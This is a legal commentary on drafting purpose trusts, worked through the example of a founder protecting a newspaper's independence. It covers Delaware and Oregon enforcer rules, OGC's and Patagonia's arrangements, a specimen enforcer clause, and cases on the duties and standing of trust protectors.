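If the deed appoints two enforcers, both must now agree before they use a power, unless the deed provides otherwise. Three or more act by majority. If a founder appoints two enforcers in case one is lazy or dishonest, that one may therefore be able to block a lawsuit. She can avoid this by providing in the deed that each may sue alone.

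The Act also widened the definition of "officeholder" to include anyone with the power to appoint or remove a trust's fiduciaries or non-fiduciaries. If the deed lets the local journalists' union choose the trustees, the union can now ask the court to remove a trustee.

A new section, 3327A, deals with vacancies when the deed has no workable way to fill them. If the trust is continuing, the current beneficiaries and those who would take the property when it ends may choose a new officeholder by unanimous consent. A purpose trust has no current beneficiaries, but it may well have someone who would take the property when it ends. The founder's nephew, who receives the shares if the trust ends, could argue that he alone may choose the next enforcer. A court might reject that argument because section 3556 already provides for the court to appoint one. The deed can avoid the dispute by naming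 successors or someone to choose them. It should also require the office to be filled, because section 3327A does not require this when the deed allows the office to stay vacant.

Delaware trustees could already create a new trust and merge the old one with it, and the last change lets them choose which of the two deeds governs afterwards. The merger must not materially change a beneficiary's interest, but this main limit gives no protection in a trust without beneficiaries. Section 3541 still protects the purpose, and the trustees still owe fiduciary duties when they use the power. However, they might try to use a merger to replace the enforcement terms, for example by substituting a friendlier enforcer. A court could well treat that as an abuse if somebody challenged it. The simpler protection is a clause requiring the enforcer's consent to any merger that affects the enforcer.

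### The lack of court decisions

There appears to be no reported decision applying section 3556, before or after the 2025 changes. The closest case concerns a trust that Mary Latimer created with $5,000 in 1924 to maintain two burial lots in a Wilmington cemetery. By 2013 the fund held about $500,000, and in ten years the trustee had spent only $13,070.50 on the lots. The cemetery was running a deficit and asked for 3% of the fund each year, about $15,000, partly for its general upkeep. The trustee joined the request.

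Vice Chancellor Laster refused the cemetery's request in *In re Latimer Trust* (2013). Burial trusts have their own section of the code, and he mentioned section 3556 only in passing. He added that the statute on changing a trust's purpose would not have helped the cemetery even if it had applied, because the purpose was still lawful and the trust still served it. The trust had far more money than the purpose needed, but he did not consider that a reason to change the purpose.

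The decision suggests that Delaware judges will take an unusual private purpose seriously. The opinion lists lawyers only for the cemetery and the trustee, who wanted the same result, so the judge had to protect Latimer's purpose himself. He could do so because the petitioners needed his permission, but trustees who believe they already have the power to sell a newspaper do not have to ask a court first.

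### Testing the most restrictive deed

Suppose the founder's deed appoints the retired editor as the only enforcer, gives her exclusive standing, makes her role non-fiduciary and bars everyone else from petitioning for a new enforcer. Section 3556 allows each of these terms. The trustees then sell to the rich buyer, and the editor, who now works for him, does nothing.

The trustees have still breached the trust. Under section 3303(a), a deed can reduce their liability but cannot excuse their own wilful misconduct. Wilful misconduct means malice, fraud or seeking an unconscionable advantage, and does not include carelessness or recklessness. However, it is hard to find someone who can bring the claim.

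The reporters cannot sue the trustees or ask for a new enforcer. A claim against the editor would also be difficult, because she could reply that a non-fiduciary has no duty to act. The wider definition of "trustee" brings her within the code's rules on liability even if she is not a fiduciary, but a claimant would still have to show that she breached a duty. The rule on wilful misconduct does not clearly help either, because it refers to a fiduciary's misconduct.

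If the founder is alive, she can argue that section 3303(b) gives her a right to sue. The trustees will answer that the deed gives exclusive standing to the editor, that the founder chose those terms, and that section 3303(a) lets a deed restrict the general law. The trustees probably have the better argument, because "exclusive" is hard to reconcile with an unwritten exception for the founder.

The founder has a better chance under section 3327, which lets a settlor ask the court to remove a trustee or another officeholder. She can argue that exclusive standing covers lawsuits to enforce the trust's terms, not requests for removal. If the court removed the editor, it could appoint a new enforcer to sue over the sale. A dissenting trustee could make the same request, as could the journalists' union if it had power to appoint trustees. A deed could try to exclude these requests too, and no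 court seems to have decided whether that would work.

Once the founder is dead, the trustees may all agree to the sale, and there may be no other officeholder. Section 3327 then leaves only the court's power to remove an officeholder on its own initiative, which a judge cannot use without learning about the sale. The reporters might argue that the deed prevents the court from removing a trustee for wilful misconduct, contrary to section 3303(a). But that limit applies to what section 3303 permits, and it is section 3556 that permits exclusive standing. In practice, the newspaper's independence would depend on the trustees and the editor.

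The Cayman Islands also limit standing to enforcers, but trustees there must go to court if the trust lacks a suitable enforcer. Delaware has no such rule, so a Delaware deed can remove more of the protection than a Cayman deed can.

### Choosing how much to restrict

Limiting who can sue has good reasons behind it. Morris Nichols welcomes exclusive standing because it lets a drafter state clearly who may enforce the trust. If every reader and reporter could sue, the trustees might spend the trust's money on lawyers. A rejected buyer could also pressure the trustees by funding a reporter's petition. Making the enforcer's role non-fiduciary may also help the founder recruit an experienced editor who would refuse the job if she could be personally liable for every decision not to sue.

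These reasons support some restrictions better than others. Exclusive standing does the most to prevent nuisance suits, and it is tolerable if someone can replace an enforcer who fails. Barring petitions adds less protection, because a petitioner has to persuade a judge and even then may get only a new enforcer, not control of the lawsuit. It also removes an outsider's main way to deal with an enforcer who has changed sides. Removing the enforcer's fiduciary status makes that failure harder to challenge. A founder worried about recruiting an enforcer can instead limit the editor's liability for honest mistakes and have the trust pay her legal costs.

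The founder could therefore give the editor exclusive standing, keep her a fiduciary, and allow only the journalists' union and one press-freedom organisation to petition to replace the editor. The deed should also state that the founder keeps, for life, the right to sue. Otherwise, she may have no standing to sue during the sale.

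## Choosing an enforcer and writing the appointment

If the deed gives only the retired editor standing to sue, the newspaper's protection depends on how well she does the job. The founder has to decide who will be the enforcer, what duties the enforcer will have, what information the enforcer must receive, who will pay for the work and who will choose a successor. Most American statutes leave these decisions to the deed. Oregon's law on stewardship trusts has fuller default rules, so it is a useful model even for a deed governed by another state's law.

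### Oregon's stewardship trust

A stewardship trust is a purpose trust that holds a business. Oregon created it in 2019 through chapter 162 of that year's laws, now section 130.193 of its code. Gary, a law professor, drafted the statute with two lawyers and an executive of Organically Grown Company (OGC), which had set up its own trust in Delaware a year earlier.

The drafters wanted to fix three problems with section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code. First, it limits how long a trust can last, to 90 years in Oregon's version, which concerns owners who hope their company will continue indefinitely. Second, it lets a court remove property that the trust's purpose does not need. A court used a similar power to cut Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog to $2 million, and the managers of a business would not want a judge deciding how much of the company the trust's purpose requires. Third, it provides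 for an enforcer but gives little other guidance to the people running the trust. Delaware's statute has no time limit and does not let a court remove excess property, but Gary found that it provides just as little structure.

Oregon divides the work among a trustee, one or more enforcers and a "trust stewardship committee", whose members this section calls stewards. The table shows the rules that apply unless the deed changes them.

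| Role | Main work | Who fills a vacancy | Who can remove the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Holds the shares and follows the stewards' directions | The stewards | The stewards, with or without cause |
| Stewards (at least three) | Vote the shares and direct any payments from the trust | Whoever the deed designates, then the enforcers if unanimous, then the court | All the other stewards, acting together |
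| Enforcers (at least one) | Enforce the purpose and the terms of the trust | Whoever the deed designates; the court if no enforcer is left | The stewards, with or without cause |

Subsection 13 of the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Stewardship trust* (2019) prohibits anyone from holding two of these roles at once, but it does not stop a director or employee of the company from becoming an enforcer.

Suppose the newspaper's founder uses this structure, with a bank as trustee, and the stewards decide to sell to the rich buyer. The stewards must notify the enforcers before they use the trustee's rights over the shares. The bank must refuse to carry out the sale if it is "manifestly contrary to the terms of the trust", or if the bank knows the sale would be a serious breach of fiduciary duty. If the bank goes ahead anyway, the enforcers can sue. They would probably concentrate on the stewards, who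 made the decision and are fiduciaries, because the bank is liable only for wilful misconduct.

The default rules also seriously weaken enforcers by letting a majority of the stewards remove one without giving a reason. Changing or ending the trust requires the agreement of every steward and every enforcer, but if one of three enforcers objects to dropping the newspaper's independence, the stewards can notify the enforcers, remove the objector and get the other two to agree. Gary sees a separation of power in the rule that the stewards cannot appoint the replacement unless the deed allows it. That rule helps when the office is empty but not when two compliant enforcers remain. The founder should use the deed to take away the stewards' power to remove enforcers.

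### Who should hold the office

An individual who knows the business, such as the retired editor, can tell a threat to the newspaper's independence from an ordinary argument about budgets. She costs little and can act quickly. But she will eventually die or become unable to serve. Gary also doubts that one person can reflect the wishes of everyone with a stake in a business.

A professional firm, such as a trust company, can serve longer and should keep proper files. But it may know nothing about newspapers. Gary thinks even a bank with a strong trust department might not be the ideal overseer of a business. These firms also depend on trustees for work, so a firm that sues a trustee may lose future clients.

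A nonprofit with a related mission already cares about the purpose. Groff and Gary (2023), in *Patagonia, Purpose Trusts, and Stewardship Trusts*, suggest a land conservancy as the enforcer for a farm devoted to conservation, but acknowledge that managing conservation easements differs from running a farm. For the newspaper, the enforcer could be a press-freedom organisation. It might lose interest, merge with another group, come to rely on the newspaper's donations, or refuse to spend its own donors' money on a private trust's lawsuit. The founder should get its written acceptance and name a substitute.

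A panel can combine these strengths, but it costs more, and each member may assume that another is reading the accounts. One reliable person and a named successor are probably enough for a trust that maintains a family grave. A panel is worth the expense when the trust holds a company that someone may want to buy. The newspaper's founder could appoint the editor, a trust lawyer with no ties to the trustees, and a nominee of the press-freedom organisation.

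The trustees should not select the enforcer or set the enforcer's pay. An enforcer who depends on them can look independent for years. For example, the trustees' minutes may show that they renew the appointment each year, the enforcer's firm may earn larger fees from their other trusts, or the enforcer may use the trustees' lawyer. A long record without complaints proves little, because a good enforcer of a well-run trust would have the same record. A better check is whether the enforcer has ever questioned a decision in writing and how the trustees responded.

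### How OGC and Patagonia filled the role

OGC's trust uses different names from Oregon's statute. Its "Trust Protector Committee" does the work of the stewards, and the Trust Enforcers are a separate group. In its autumn newsletter, OGC (2025) listed three enforcers: Mike Neubeck (chair), Kate Danaher and Andy Westlund. They serve staggered three-year terms and may take legal action to uphold the trust agreement.

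The company's board, the Board of Governors, appoints the enforcers. The protector committee evaluates that board, and also elects it if the committee votes the trust's shares as stewards do in Oregon. The committee would then choose the people who appoint its enforcers.

This arrangement is less closed because stakeholders (employees, farmers, customers, investors and community allies) elect the protector committee. The enforcers oversee that election and decide who qualifies to vote. By Gary's account, an employee needed at least three years' service and a pass on a written test about the trust's purposes and governance. The enforcers also handle stakeholders' grievances, so they may have to judge a complaint about their own decision to refuse someone a vote. A drafter could avoid this by assigning voting disputes to someone else.

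Danaher's appointment shows how hard it can be to define independence. She joined the enforcers in November 2022, according to Organically Grown Company's *Report for Friends of OGC* (2023). She had been chief lending officer at RSF Social Finance, where she championed the deal that helped move OGC into trust ownership. RSF's loan paid for half of the voting shares. Her background meant she knew the trust unusually well, and nothing suggests that it affected her work as an enforcer. But a lender's interest in being repaid can conflict with the trust's purpose. A rule against recent lenders would have made the board consider that conflict before choosing her.

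Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, has disclosed less about its arrangements. The Patagonia Purpose Trust owns all of the voting stock, which is 2% of the company. In *Earth is now our only shareholder*, Chouinard (2022) writes that his family elects and oversees the trust's leadership and that family members also sit on the company's board. He does not mention an enforcer. Fast Company Middle East's *Patagonia reinvents itself again* reports that the trust has an independent "Protector" that can monitor and enforce its purpose, but does not identify the Protector or whoever appoints it.

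Patagonia's Protector therefore seems to do the job of OGC's enforcers rather than its protector committee. The Protector's independence is hard to judge without knowing who can dismiss and pay them. If the family has those powers, it oversees both the trust's leaders and the Protector who is supposed to hold those leaders to the purpose.

### One enforcer or several

A single enforcer can sue without persuading anyone else, which matters most when a sale is days away. But relying on one person leaves the purpose unprotected if that person is ill or has changed sides.

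Two enforcers can block each other under Oregon's majority rule, as they can in Delaware. With three, any two can sue even if the third refuses.

A panel also makes the trust harder to change. Every serving enforcer must normally agree to a change made out of court, so a buyer has to win over three people instead of one. The founder should keep that rule, let a majority decide on lawsuits, and let any single enforcer ask a court for a temporary order. The order can keep the shares in the trust while the panel decides whether to continue the case.

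### A duty to sue or only a power

In Oregon, each enforcer "shall enforce the purpose and the terms of the trust" and must act as a fiduciary. Delaware's statute does not expressly require an enforcer to sue.

A mere power to sue makes it easier to drop weak cases, but an enforcer who does nothing is then hard to criticise.

A strict duty to sue over every breach removes that excuse, but it could waste the trust's money on lawsuits over trivial failures, such as accounts that arrive a week late, and would make settlement difficult.

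The best approach for most trusts is to require the enforcer to investigate any credible sign of a breach, decide by a deadline whether to sue, and write down the reasons. The deed should require a lawsuit over a serious breach unless the enforcer reasonably concludes that suing would do the purpose more harm than good. The enforcer can then decline a bad case, and anyone reviewing the decision can read the reasons for it.

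The two descriptions of Oregon's enforcer differ in emphasis. *Description of roles in a Stewardship Trust as described in HB 2598* (2019), from the office of the bill's sponsor, Representative Julie Fahey, describes someone who acts "in the rare event of a dispute". Groff and Gary expect the enforcer to stay informed about the business and step in if it drifts too far from its mission. Their description suits a company better, because a gradual change may never produce a dispute. If the newspaper slowly stops investigating its largest advertiser, nobody outside the newsroom may complain.

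### What the enforcer should see

Oregon's enforcers must receive an annual report from the trustee and a separate report from the stewards at least once a year. The stewards' report must list the trust's property, liabilities, receipts and spending. Subsection 9 of the Oregon Legislature's bill also requires the stewards to keep the enforcers "reasonably informed" between reports about the trust's administration and the facts they need to protect its purposes.

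Other states require less reporting. South Dakota requires no reports or accountings for a purpose trust unless a court orders them, and in Delaware the enforcer generally has to ask for information. A deed in either state should specify what the trustees must send the enforcer and when.

Even Oregon's rules leave gaps. The stewards supply much of the information in the trustee's report, so both reports may contain the same mistake or omission. A financial report can also miss the most important decisions. The newspaper trust's accounts would show the same shares from year to year even if the company's board dismissed the editor or gave an advertiser control over coverage. Fast Company Middle East describes a similar risk at Patagonia, where "reinvesting in the business" might mean large pay rises for executives. That spending would appear in the company's accounts, not the trust's.

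The deed should therefore require the trustees to use their rights as shareholders to obtain company papers for the enforcer. For the newspaper, these would include the annual accounts, the board minutes about editorial appointments, and any offer for the shares. The enforcer will have to keep them confidential, except as far as a lawsuit requires their disclosure.

Attending meetings as well as reading papers lets an enforcer ask why the trustees rejected an alternative. But an enforcer who attends every meeting may start to feel responsible for the decisions. The founder could let the enforcer attend and speak but not vote, and exclude the enforcer when the trustees discuss their own legal advice about a dispute between them. She should also require written reasons for any decision that affects control of the newspaper or its editor.

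Oregon requires notice to the enforcers before the stewards vote or sell the shares, but the statute does not set a minimum notice period, so an email an hour before the signing might be enough. A period of 60 days would give the enforcer time to hire a lawyer and ask for a temporary order.

An enforcer who never asks for papers is easy to detect if someone checks. The correspondence file contains no requests, or years of reports and no replies, and the enforcer may not know who chairs the company's board. To reveal this early, the deed can require the enforcer to publish a short annual statement of the papers they read and the questions they asked. OGC's enforcers publish something similar, although their 2025 report covers activities more than findings.

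### Paying for the office and for a lawsuit

An unpaid enforcer can displease the trustees without risking a fee, but may give the job little time. South Dakota entitles an enforcer to compensation unless the deed provides otherwise. A founder who wants someone to read quarterly papers for decades should set a fee in the deed, link it to inflation and forbid the trustees to reduce it.

Lawsuits are a bigger problem, because a trust that owns a company may have almost no cash. OGC intends to spend or distribute its earnings at the company level and pays the trust's administrative expenses, so that the trust has no taxable income. This makes sense for tax, but an enforcer who relied on the company for legal fees would need the defendants' allies to pay for the case.

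The founder should therefore give the trust a separate reserve that only the enforcers can spend. The tax cost is modest. In 2019, trusts paid the top federal rate of 37% on income above $12,750, so a trust with a $1 million reserve earning 4% would have owed roughly $10,000 at that rate, on about $27,000 of the income.

To set the amount, she can ask a litigation lawyer to estimate the cost of a contested case through trial. Suppose the estimate is $700,000, including $90,000 for a temporary order, and the reserve holds $150,000. The enforcer can afford to stop the sale for a few weeks but not to finish the case, so the trustees can win by waiting. If an enforcer sends strong letters and then accepts a poor settlement, an inadequate reserve may be the reason. Comparing the balance with a current estimate every few years can reveal the problem earlier. At 3% annual inflation, a reserve that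 stays at $200,000 for 30 years will buy only what about $82,000 buys today.

A court's award of legal fees cannot replace the reserve, because it usually comes after the work is done and a losing enforcer may get nothing.

The enforcer also needs an indemnity, a promise that the trust will cover the legal costs and liabilities of the office. It should apply even if the enforcer loses, because few people would otherwise risk their savings on a difficult case. It should pay bills as they arrive and exclude dishonesty and wilful misconduct. Since the trust may own nothing but shares, the founder could have the company give the same promise in a separate contract.

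### Succession, removal and conflicts

*Governance in a Stewardship Trust as described in HB 2598* (2019), a diagram from Fahey's office, shows that in the Oregon design the settlor appoints the first enforcers and the deed determines how to choose their successors. A list of named successors is simple but eventually runs out, while an outside organisation can last longer. Letting the enforcers choose their own successors preserves their independence from the trustees, but a panel that has become lazy will probably choose similar people.

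The journalists' union could do this for the newspaper, but it also negotiates pay with the company and might use an appointment to pressure management. The founder can reduce that risk by barring union officers from the panel and giving the union only one of the three seats.

An Oregon enforcer can resign with 30 days' notice unless the deed provides otherwise. In Delaware, as Morris Nichols explains, 30 days' written notice is also enough if the deed provides a way to appoint a successor but does not mention resignation. An enforcer could therefore leave during a lawsuit. The deed should delay a resignation until a successor accepts the office, but for no more than perhaps 90 days, so that nobody has to serve indefinitely.

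An Oregon court must name an enforcer if none is acting, but it will not know about the vacancy until someone reports it. The founder should require the trustees to report a vacancy within days and to ask the court to fill it if the appointing organisation misses a deadline. The ban on changing the deed during a vacancy should also cover selling the shares, so that the trustees gain nothing from delay. Signs of a neglected vacancy include reports still addressed to someone who has died and amendments without an enforcer's signature.

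It should be possible to remove an enforcer, but not at the request of the people the enforcer is suing. A court or an independent organisation can decide whether an enforcer has become unfit. The deed should list clear grounds for removal, such as missing three meetings in a row or hiding a conflict of interest.

Conflict-of-interest rules have to cover money and relationships as well as job titles. Oregon's ban on holding two roles would not stop the rich buyer's business partner from becoming an enforcer, but a five-year ban on trustees, stewards, company insiders, lenders and likely buyers would. The five-year ban would also exclude a recently retired editor, so the founder may want to make an exception for the first appointment.

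Some deeds give enforcers other jobs that create conflicts. Groff and Gary describe a founder who sells her shares to the trust and keeps a power over it during the sale so that US tax law treats the trust's income as hers. The enforcer later removes that power, which ends the founder's liability for tax on the trust's income. The deed should specify the date or event on which the enforcer must do this, so that the enforcer does not have to bargain with the founder over her tax bill.

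### A specimen clause

The following clause is for the newspaper's founder under Delaware law. It assumes that the deed defines the Purpose, the Company, the Union and the Press Organisation. A lawyer would need to adapt it to the rest of the deed.

| Specimen wording | Reason |
|---|---|
| **1. Office.** Three Enforcers shall hold office as fiduciaries. The Settlor appoints A for one year, B for two and C for three. Each successor serves three years. | The terms end in different years, so the panel never loses all of its experience at once. |
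| **2. Independence.** No person may serve who is, or in the past five years was, a Trustee, an officer of the Union, or a director, employee, lender or prospective buyer of the Company, or who is a close relative or business partner of such a person. The five-year rule does not apply to A's past employment. | A is the retired editor. The exception covers her old job but would not let her work for the buyer. |
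| **3. Duty.** On learning of a possible breach of trust, the Enforcers shall investigate it and record within 30 days whether they will sue, and why. They shall sue over a serious breach unless they reasonably conclude that a suit would harm the Purpose. Two may act for all. Any one may seek a temporary order. | An enforcer can decline a weak case but cannot simply ignore it. One dishonest or absent member cannot stop the other two. |
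| **4. Information.** Each quarter, the Trustees shall send the Enforcers the accounts and minutes of the trust and the Company. They shall give 60 days' written notice, with reasons, before they sell shares or approve a change of editor. | The enforcers do not have to know what to ask for. The trustees will need enough votes or a contract with the Company to obtain its minutes. |
| **5. Money.** The Trustees shall keep a reserve of $700,000, adjusted yearly for inflation, which only the Enforcers may spend, and only on enforcement. The trust shall pay the Enforcers' costs and liabilities as they arise, except those due to dishonesty or wilful misconduct. | The amount comes from the litigation estimate above. The founder must supply the cash at the start and a source for later top-ups. |
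| **6. Succession.** The Union, the Press Organisation and the remaining Enforcers shall each fill one seat, which the schedule assigns. If a seat stays empty for 60 days, the Trustees shall ask the Court of Chancery to fill it. | No single group controls the panel. The schedule should also name a replacement for an organisation that closes. |
| **7. Protection.** Only the Court of Chancery may remove an Enforcer. While fewer than two Enforcers serve, the Trustees shall not sell shares, merge the trust or change this deed. | The trustees cannot dismiss an enforcer who sues them, and they have a reason to fill vacancies quickly. |

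In Oregon, the founder would also have to apply clauses 2, 4 and 7 to the stewards, since they control the shares. Clause 7 would need to state that it replaces the stewards' default power to remove an enforcer.

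## Giving powers to a trust protector and deciding what duties come with them

The newspaper's enforcers can ask a court to stop a bad sale, but a lawsuit is expensive and the judge may refuse. The founder may therefore want to appoint a trust protector with the power to veto the sale or replace the trustees without going to court.

A protector changes or blocks decisions about the trust, while an enforcer goes to court to hold people to its terms. In most places, though not in New Hampshire, one person holds both roles only if the deed says so. In *A and 6 others v C and 13 others*, the leading judgment on protectors, Briggs and Richards (2026) held that "protector" has no settled legal meaning. They quoted a Bermuda judge who had treated "watchdog" and "enforcer" as other names for the same role. A drafter should therefore list the powers rather than rely on the title.

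Appointing one person as both protector and enforcer saves a fee, but a protector who approved the sale might then be the only person who could sue over it. The newspaper's founder should appoint a different person to each role.

### Which powers help to uphold a purpose

Protectors became common in offshore trusts in the mid to late 1980s. A family that moved its trust to Bermuda or Jersey usually had to use a local trust company it barely knew, so it appointed a friend or adviser as a check on the trustee. Typical powers include replacing trustees, vetoing payments, adding or excluding beneficiaries and changing the governing law. *Powers to direct* (2021), in the Missouri Revised Statutes, also allows a deed to give the protector power to end the trust in favour of its beneficiaries.

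| Power | How it could protect the newspaper | How it could harm the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Remove and appoint trustees | Replaces trustees who neglect the purpose; the new ones can sue the old ones | Installs trustees who favour the buyer |
| Veto a decision | Stops a sale before it happens | Blocks a useful step, such as replacing a director who takes orders from an advertiser |
| Amend the deed | Repairs a clause that no longer works | Weakens the purpose or the enforcers |
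| Move the trust or change its law | Avoids a new law that would end the trust | Takes the trust to a place where nobody can enforce it |
| End the trust | Unlikely to help | Releases the shares to the default taker |

The veto and the power to replace trustees are the most useful powers, and they work best together. A veto can stop a sale, but it can't correct neglect. If the trustees let an advertiser control the newspaper's coverage, they may never make a proposal that the protector could veto, so the protector would have to replace them.

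The power to amend is the most dangerous. The Delaware Code gives favourable tax treatment and easier administration as examples of reasons to amend a deed, but it does not limit protectors to those aims. The founder should exclude the purpose, the enforcers' rights and the protector's own office from any power to amend. The founder should also restrict any power to move the trust, because a move from Delaware to a state with a 21-year limit could end the enforcers' right to sue.

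A veto also needs a rule for vacancies. In the Bermuda family trusts that Briggs and Richards considered, the trustees could act without consent whenever there was no protector. Under a clause like that, the newspaper's trustees could sell the shares the day after the protector died. The founder should forbid a sale until a new protector takes office. If the deed provides no way to fill the vacancy, a court may be able to appoint someone. In *Rawcliffe v Steele*, an Isle of Man court held that it could do so for a trust that could not function without a protector.

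### The default rules on duty

A protector with power to remove a bad trustee does not necessarily have a duty to do so. American statutes differ on this.

Under section 808 of the Uniform Trust Code, anyone other than a beneficiary who holds a "power to direct" is presumed to be a fiduciary, who must act in good faith towards the trust's purposes and its beneficiaries. The official comment mentions protectors, but the section does not, and it is unclear whether a power to remove a trustee or veto a sale is a power to direct.

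The Uniform Directed Trust Act, a model law that the same commissioners approved in 2017, replaces those rules in states that adopt it. It gives a "trust director" the same fiduciary duty as a trustee in a similar position, and the duty covers both using a power and failing to use it. A deed can reduce the duty only as far as it could reduce a trustee's. But the Act does not apply to a power to appoint or remove trustees, which is often a protector's main power. Unless the deed provides otherwise, a director has no duty to monitor the trustees.

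Under Delaware's section 3313, people with authority to direct, approve or veto a trustee's decisions are fiduciaries "when exercising such authority", unless the deed says otherwise. If the newspaper's protector ignores a plan to sell, she could argue that she never exercised her authority and so owed no duty. The deed should state that her duty covers a failure to act.

| Law | Default position | Does it cover a power to remove trustees? | Can the deed make the protector a non-fiduciary? |
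|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Trust Code, section 808 | Presumed to be a fiduciary | Unclear | Probably, because it is only a presumption |
| Uniform Directed Trust Act | Same duty as a trustee in a similar position | No | No, but it can reduce the duty as it could a trustee's |
| Delaware, section 3313 | Fiduciary when using the authority | Probably | Yes |
| Missouri | Fiduciary | Yes | Yes |

Section 3313 also shifts responsibility away from Delaware trustees. A trustee who follows a protector's direction is liable only for wilful misconduct, and normally has no duty to monitor the protector or to warn anyone about a bad direction. If the deed requires the protector's consent and the protector refuses it, the trustee is not liable for the result except in cases of the trustee's own wilful misconduct or gross negligence. If the deed also makes the protector a non-fiduciary, nobody may be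 answerable for the decision.

### Whether protectors should owe duties

Stewart Sterk, a law professor, has used the idea of agency costs, the losses that arise when one person looks after another's interests, to analyse protectors. A protector can reduce those losses by checking the trustee, but someone may then have to check the protector. Alexander Bove, a trusts lawyer, has argued for treating protectors as fiduciaries. The main argument for this is that a protector who can dismiss trustees or rewrite a deed can do as much damage as a trustee, so the law should not hold the protector to a lower standard.

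The argument against duties starts from the settlor's freedom to choose. A settlor may want an old friend's honest opinion, and the friend may refuse the job if a disappointed relative could sue over it. Duties can also add a lot of work. If every protector had to monitor the trustees, the trust would pay both protectors and trustees to read the same accounts.

These objections are better arguments for limiting a protector's liability than for removing the duty of loyalty. Missouri's statute shows how a deed might do this. The trust pays the protector's reasonable costs, including the cost of defending a claim unless the protector acted in bad faith or with reckless indifference. The protector is not liable for other people's misconduct but cannot use the powers for personal benefit. A purpose trust needs that last rule more than a family trust does, because it has no beneficiaries to complain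 when a protector takes the buyer's money.

### Must a protector watch the trustees?

Missouri's courts considered this question in a case about Robert McLean, who became quadriplegic in a 1996 car accident. His lawyer, J. Michael Ponder, won him a large settlement, which went into a trust for his care. The trust deed made Ponder the trust protector, with power to remove and appoint trustees. Under the deed, he held his authority "in a fiduciary capacity" but would not be liable for anything he did in good faith.

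When the original trustees resigned in 1999, Ponder replaced them with Patrick Davis, Davis's law firm and Daniel Rau. They had referred clients to Ponder for years, and he had shared some of the resulting fees with Davis and the firm. McLean and another lawyer allegedly warned Ponder in 2000 that the trustees were misspending the trust's money. Ponder did not remove them, and he and Davis resigned in July 2001. McLean's mother later became trustee and sued.

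The trial court ruled for Ponder without a trial because it found that he had no duty to supervise the trustees. The Missouri Court of Appeals reversed that ruling in *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust v. Patrick Davis, P.C.* (Burrell and Rahmeyer, 2009). If the deed protected Ponder only when he acted in good faith, he could presumably be liable for acting in bad faith. The person who set up the trust might also have expected him to use his power against trustees who were harming it. The court held only that Ponder had not proved the absence of any duty, not that he had a duty to monitor the trustees.

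Two of the three judges agreed reluctantly. Judge Rahmeyer wrote that a right to remove trustees is not the same as a duty to remove them. Judge Parrish thought it dangerous for a trust to create an office that neither statutes nor earlier cases had defined, partly because a dispute about the office could cost too much to take to court.

The case went to trial in 2011. According to *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust v. J. Michael Ponder* (2013), the trial judge ruled that Ponder had no obligation to monitor the trustees but could not ignore conduct that threatened the trust's purposes. If he knew of such conduct, he might have had a duty to remove the trustee responsible. The judge did not let Bove, one of the trust's expert witnesses, testify about Ponder's duties, because those were a question of law.

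Ponder still won, because the trust could not prove how much money his inaction had cost it. Its other expert said Ponder should have removed the trustees in December 1999. They had spent 22% of the fund in the last three months of that year, but the expert accepted that this happened before anyone asked Ponder to act. Nobody showed which later payments were improper or what better trustees would have saved. The appeal court upheld the result in 2013 solely because the trust had not proved its loss, so it never decided whether the trial judge was right about Ponder's duty.

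A financial loss would be even harder to prove in the newspaper's case. If the protector ignores a warning and the trustees sell the shares to the rich buyer at a fair price, the trust has lost no money, so a claim for compensation would probably fail even though the purpose had been defeated. The founder should give the protector a duty to investigate warnings and state that a court may remove a protector who neglects that duty, whether or not the trust loses money.

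Missouri amended its statute on protectors in 2012 and 2018. A protector now has only the powers that the deed expressly grants, and owes the duties "to the beneficiaries, the settlor, or the trust" that the deed sets out. A protector may ask the trustee for any information relevant to those powers. The statute lets the drafter decide whether the protector has a duty to monitor, so a deed as vague as McLean's could still lead to the same dispute.

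### Can a protector sue?

Keith Wellin, an investor, created a South Dakota trust in 2009. His three children were beneficiaries and trustees. In November 2013 he appointed a lawyer, Lester Schwartz, as protector. The next month, a partnership that the children controlled sold its assets, including 896 Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway. It set aside about $50 million to repay a debt to Wellin, and the children split the other $95 million. They said they were acting responsibly, because the trust would otherwise have faced a $40 million tax bill.

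Schwartz sued the children on behalf of the trust, having already amended the deed to let the protector conduct lawsuits in which a trustee was a party. In April 2014 the US District Court for the District of South Carolina ruled in *Schwartz v. Wellin et al* that he was not a "real party in interest", someone with a legal right to bring the claim. He had suffered no injury himself, and South Dakota's list of people who could sue for others included trustees but not protectors. The court added that private parties could not settle the question in a deed.

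Schwartz got round the ruling by appointing an additional trustee, Larry McDevitt, in May. The deed allowed this, although it did not let him remove Wellin's children as trustees. In October the court allowed McDevitt to take over the lawsuit. In December the court revised its April decision. It withdrew its finding that Schwartz's litigation amendment was invalid, because it had not needed to decide that point, but it still held that a protector could not be the plaintiff.

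If the protector of a purpose trust is meant to sue, the case is a reason to appoint the protector as an enforcer too, because a power to sue in the deed may not be enough without a statute behind it. An enforcer is in a stronger position than Schwartz was, because the federal rule on plaintiffs also accepts "a party authorized by statute", and the Uniform Trust Code and Delaware law both authorise enforcers. If the founder wants to keep the roles separate, she can let the protector appoint an extra trustee who can sue, but this is slower. McDevitt waited five months for permission to take over, and the children had divided the money before the lawsuit began.

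Schwartz had also made himself harder to remove. Under the original deed, Wellin's children could replace the protector after their father died. Schwartz's amendment let them only request a committee of three experienced trust lawyers to consider the matter, no earlier than November 2018 and at most once every five years. Norton (2015), in *Schwartz v. Wellin et al*, upheld the amendment. The deed allowed the protector to amend "administrative provisions" during Wellin's lifetime, and Wellin had not dismissed Schwartz in the ten months between the amendment and his own death. Norton was less worried about an unaccountable protector because South Dakota law lets a court remove one who neglects certain statutory duties, even if the deed makes the protector a non-fiduciary.

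The amendment may have protected Wellin's wishes from children who had reason to want a weaker protector. But a dishonest protector could use the same power to keep the job. The newspaper's deed should set the removal rules from the start and prevent the protector from changing them.

### Does a protector decide afresh or only review?

Suppose the trustees propose to sell the newspaper to a respectable rival. Reasonable trustees could believe that the sale would preserve the paper's independence, but the protector disagrees. Can she veto a lawful decision because she thinks it is a bad one?

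Courts in Bermuda and Jersey gave opposite answers. The Bermuda case concerned the X Trusts, a group of family trusts worth billions of pounds, with a large stake in one company. The family began creating them in the 1950s and added protectors in the 1990s while moving them from England, mainly to Bermuda. The trustees later proposed to divide the property between two branches of the family, starting from a split of two thirds to one third. The protectors were unwilling to agree because they thought the division unfair, could not tell whether it would be revocable, and feared the company's shares would lose value if the two branches did not coordinate their votes.

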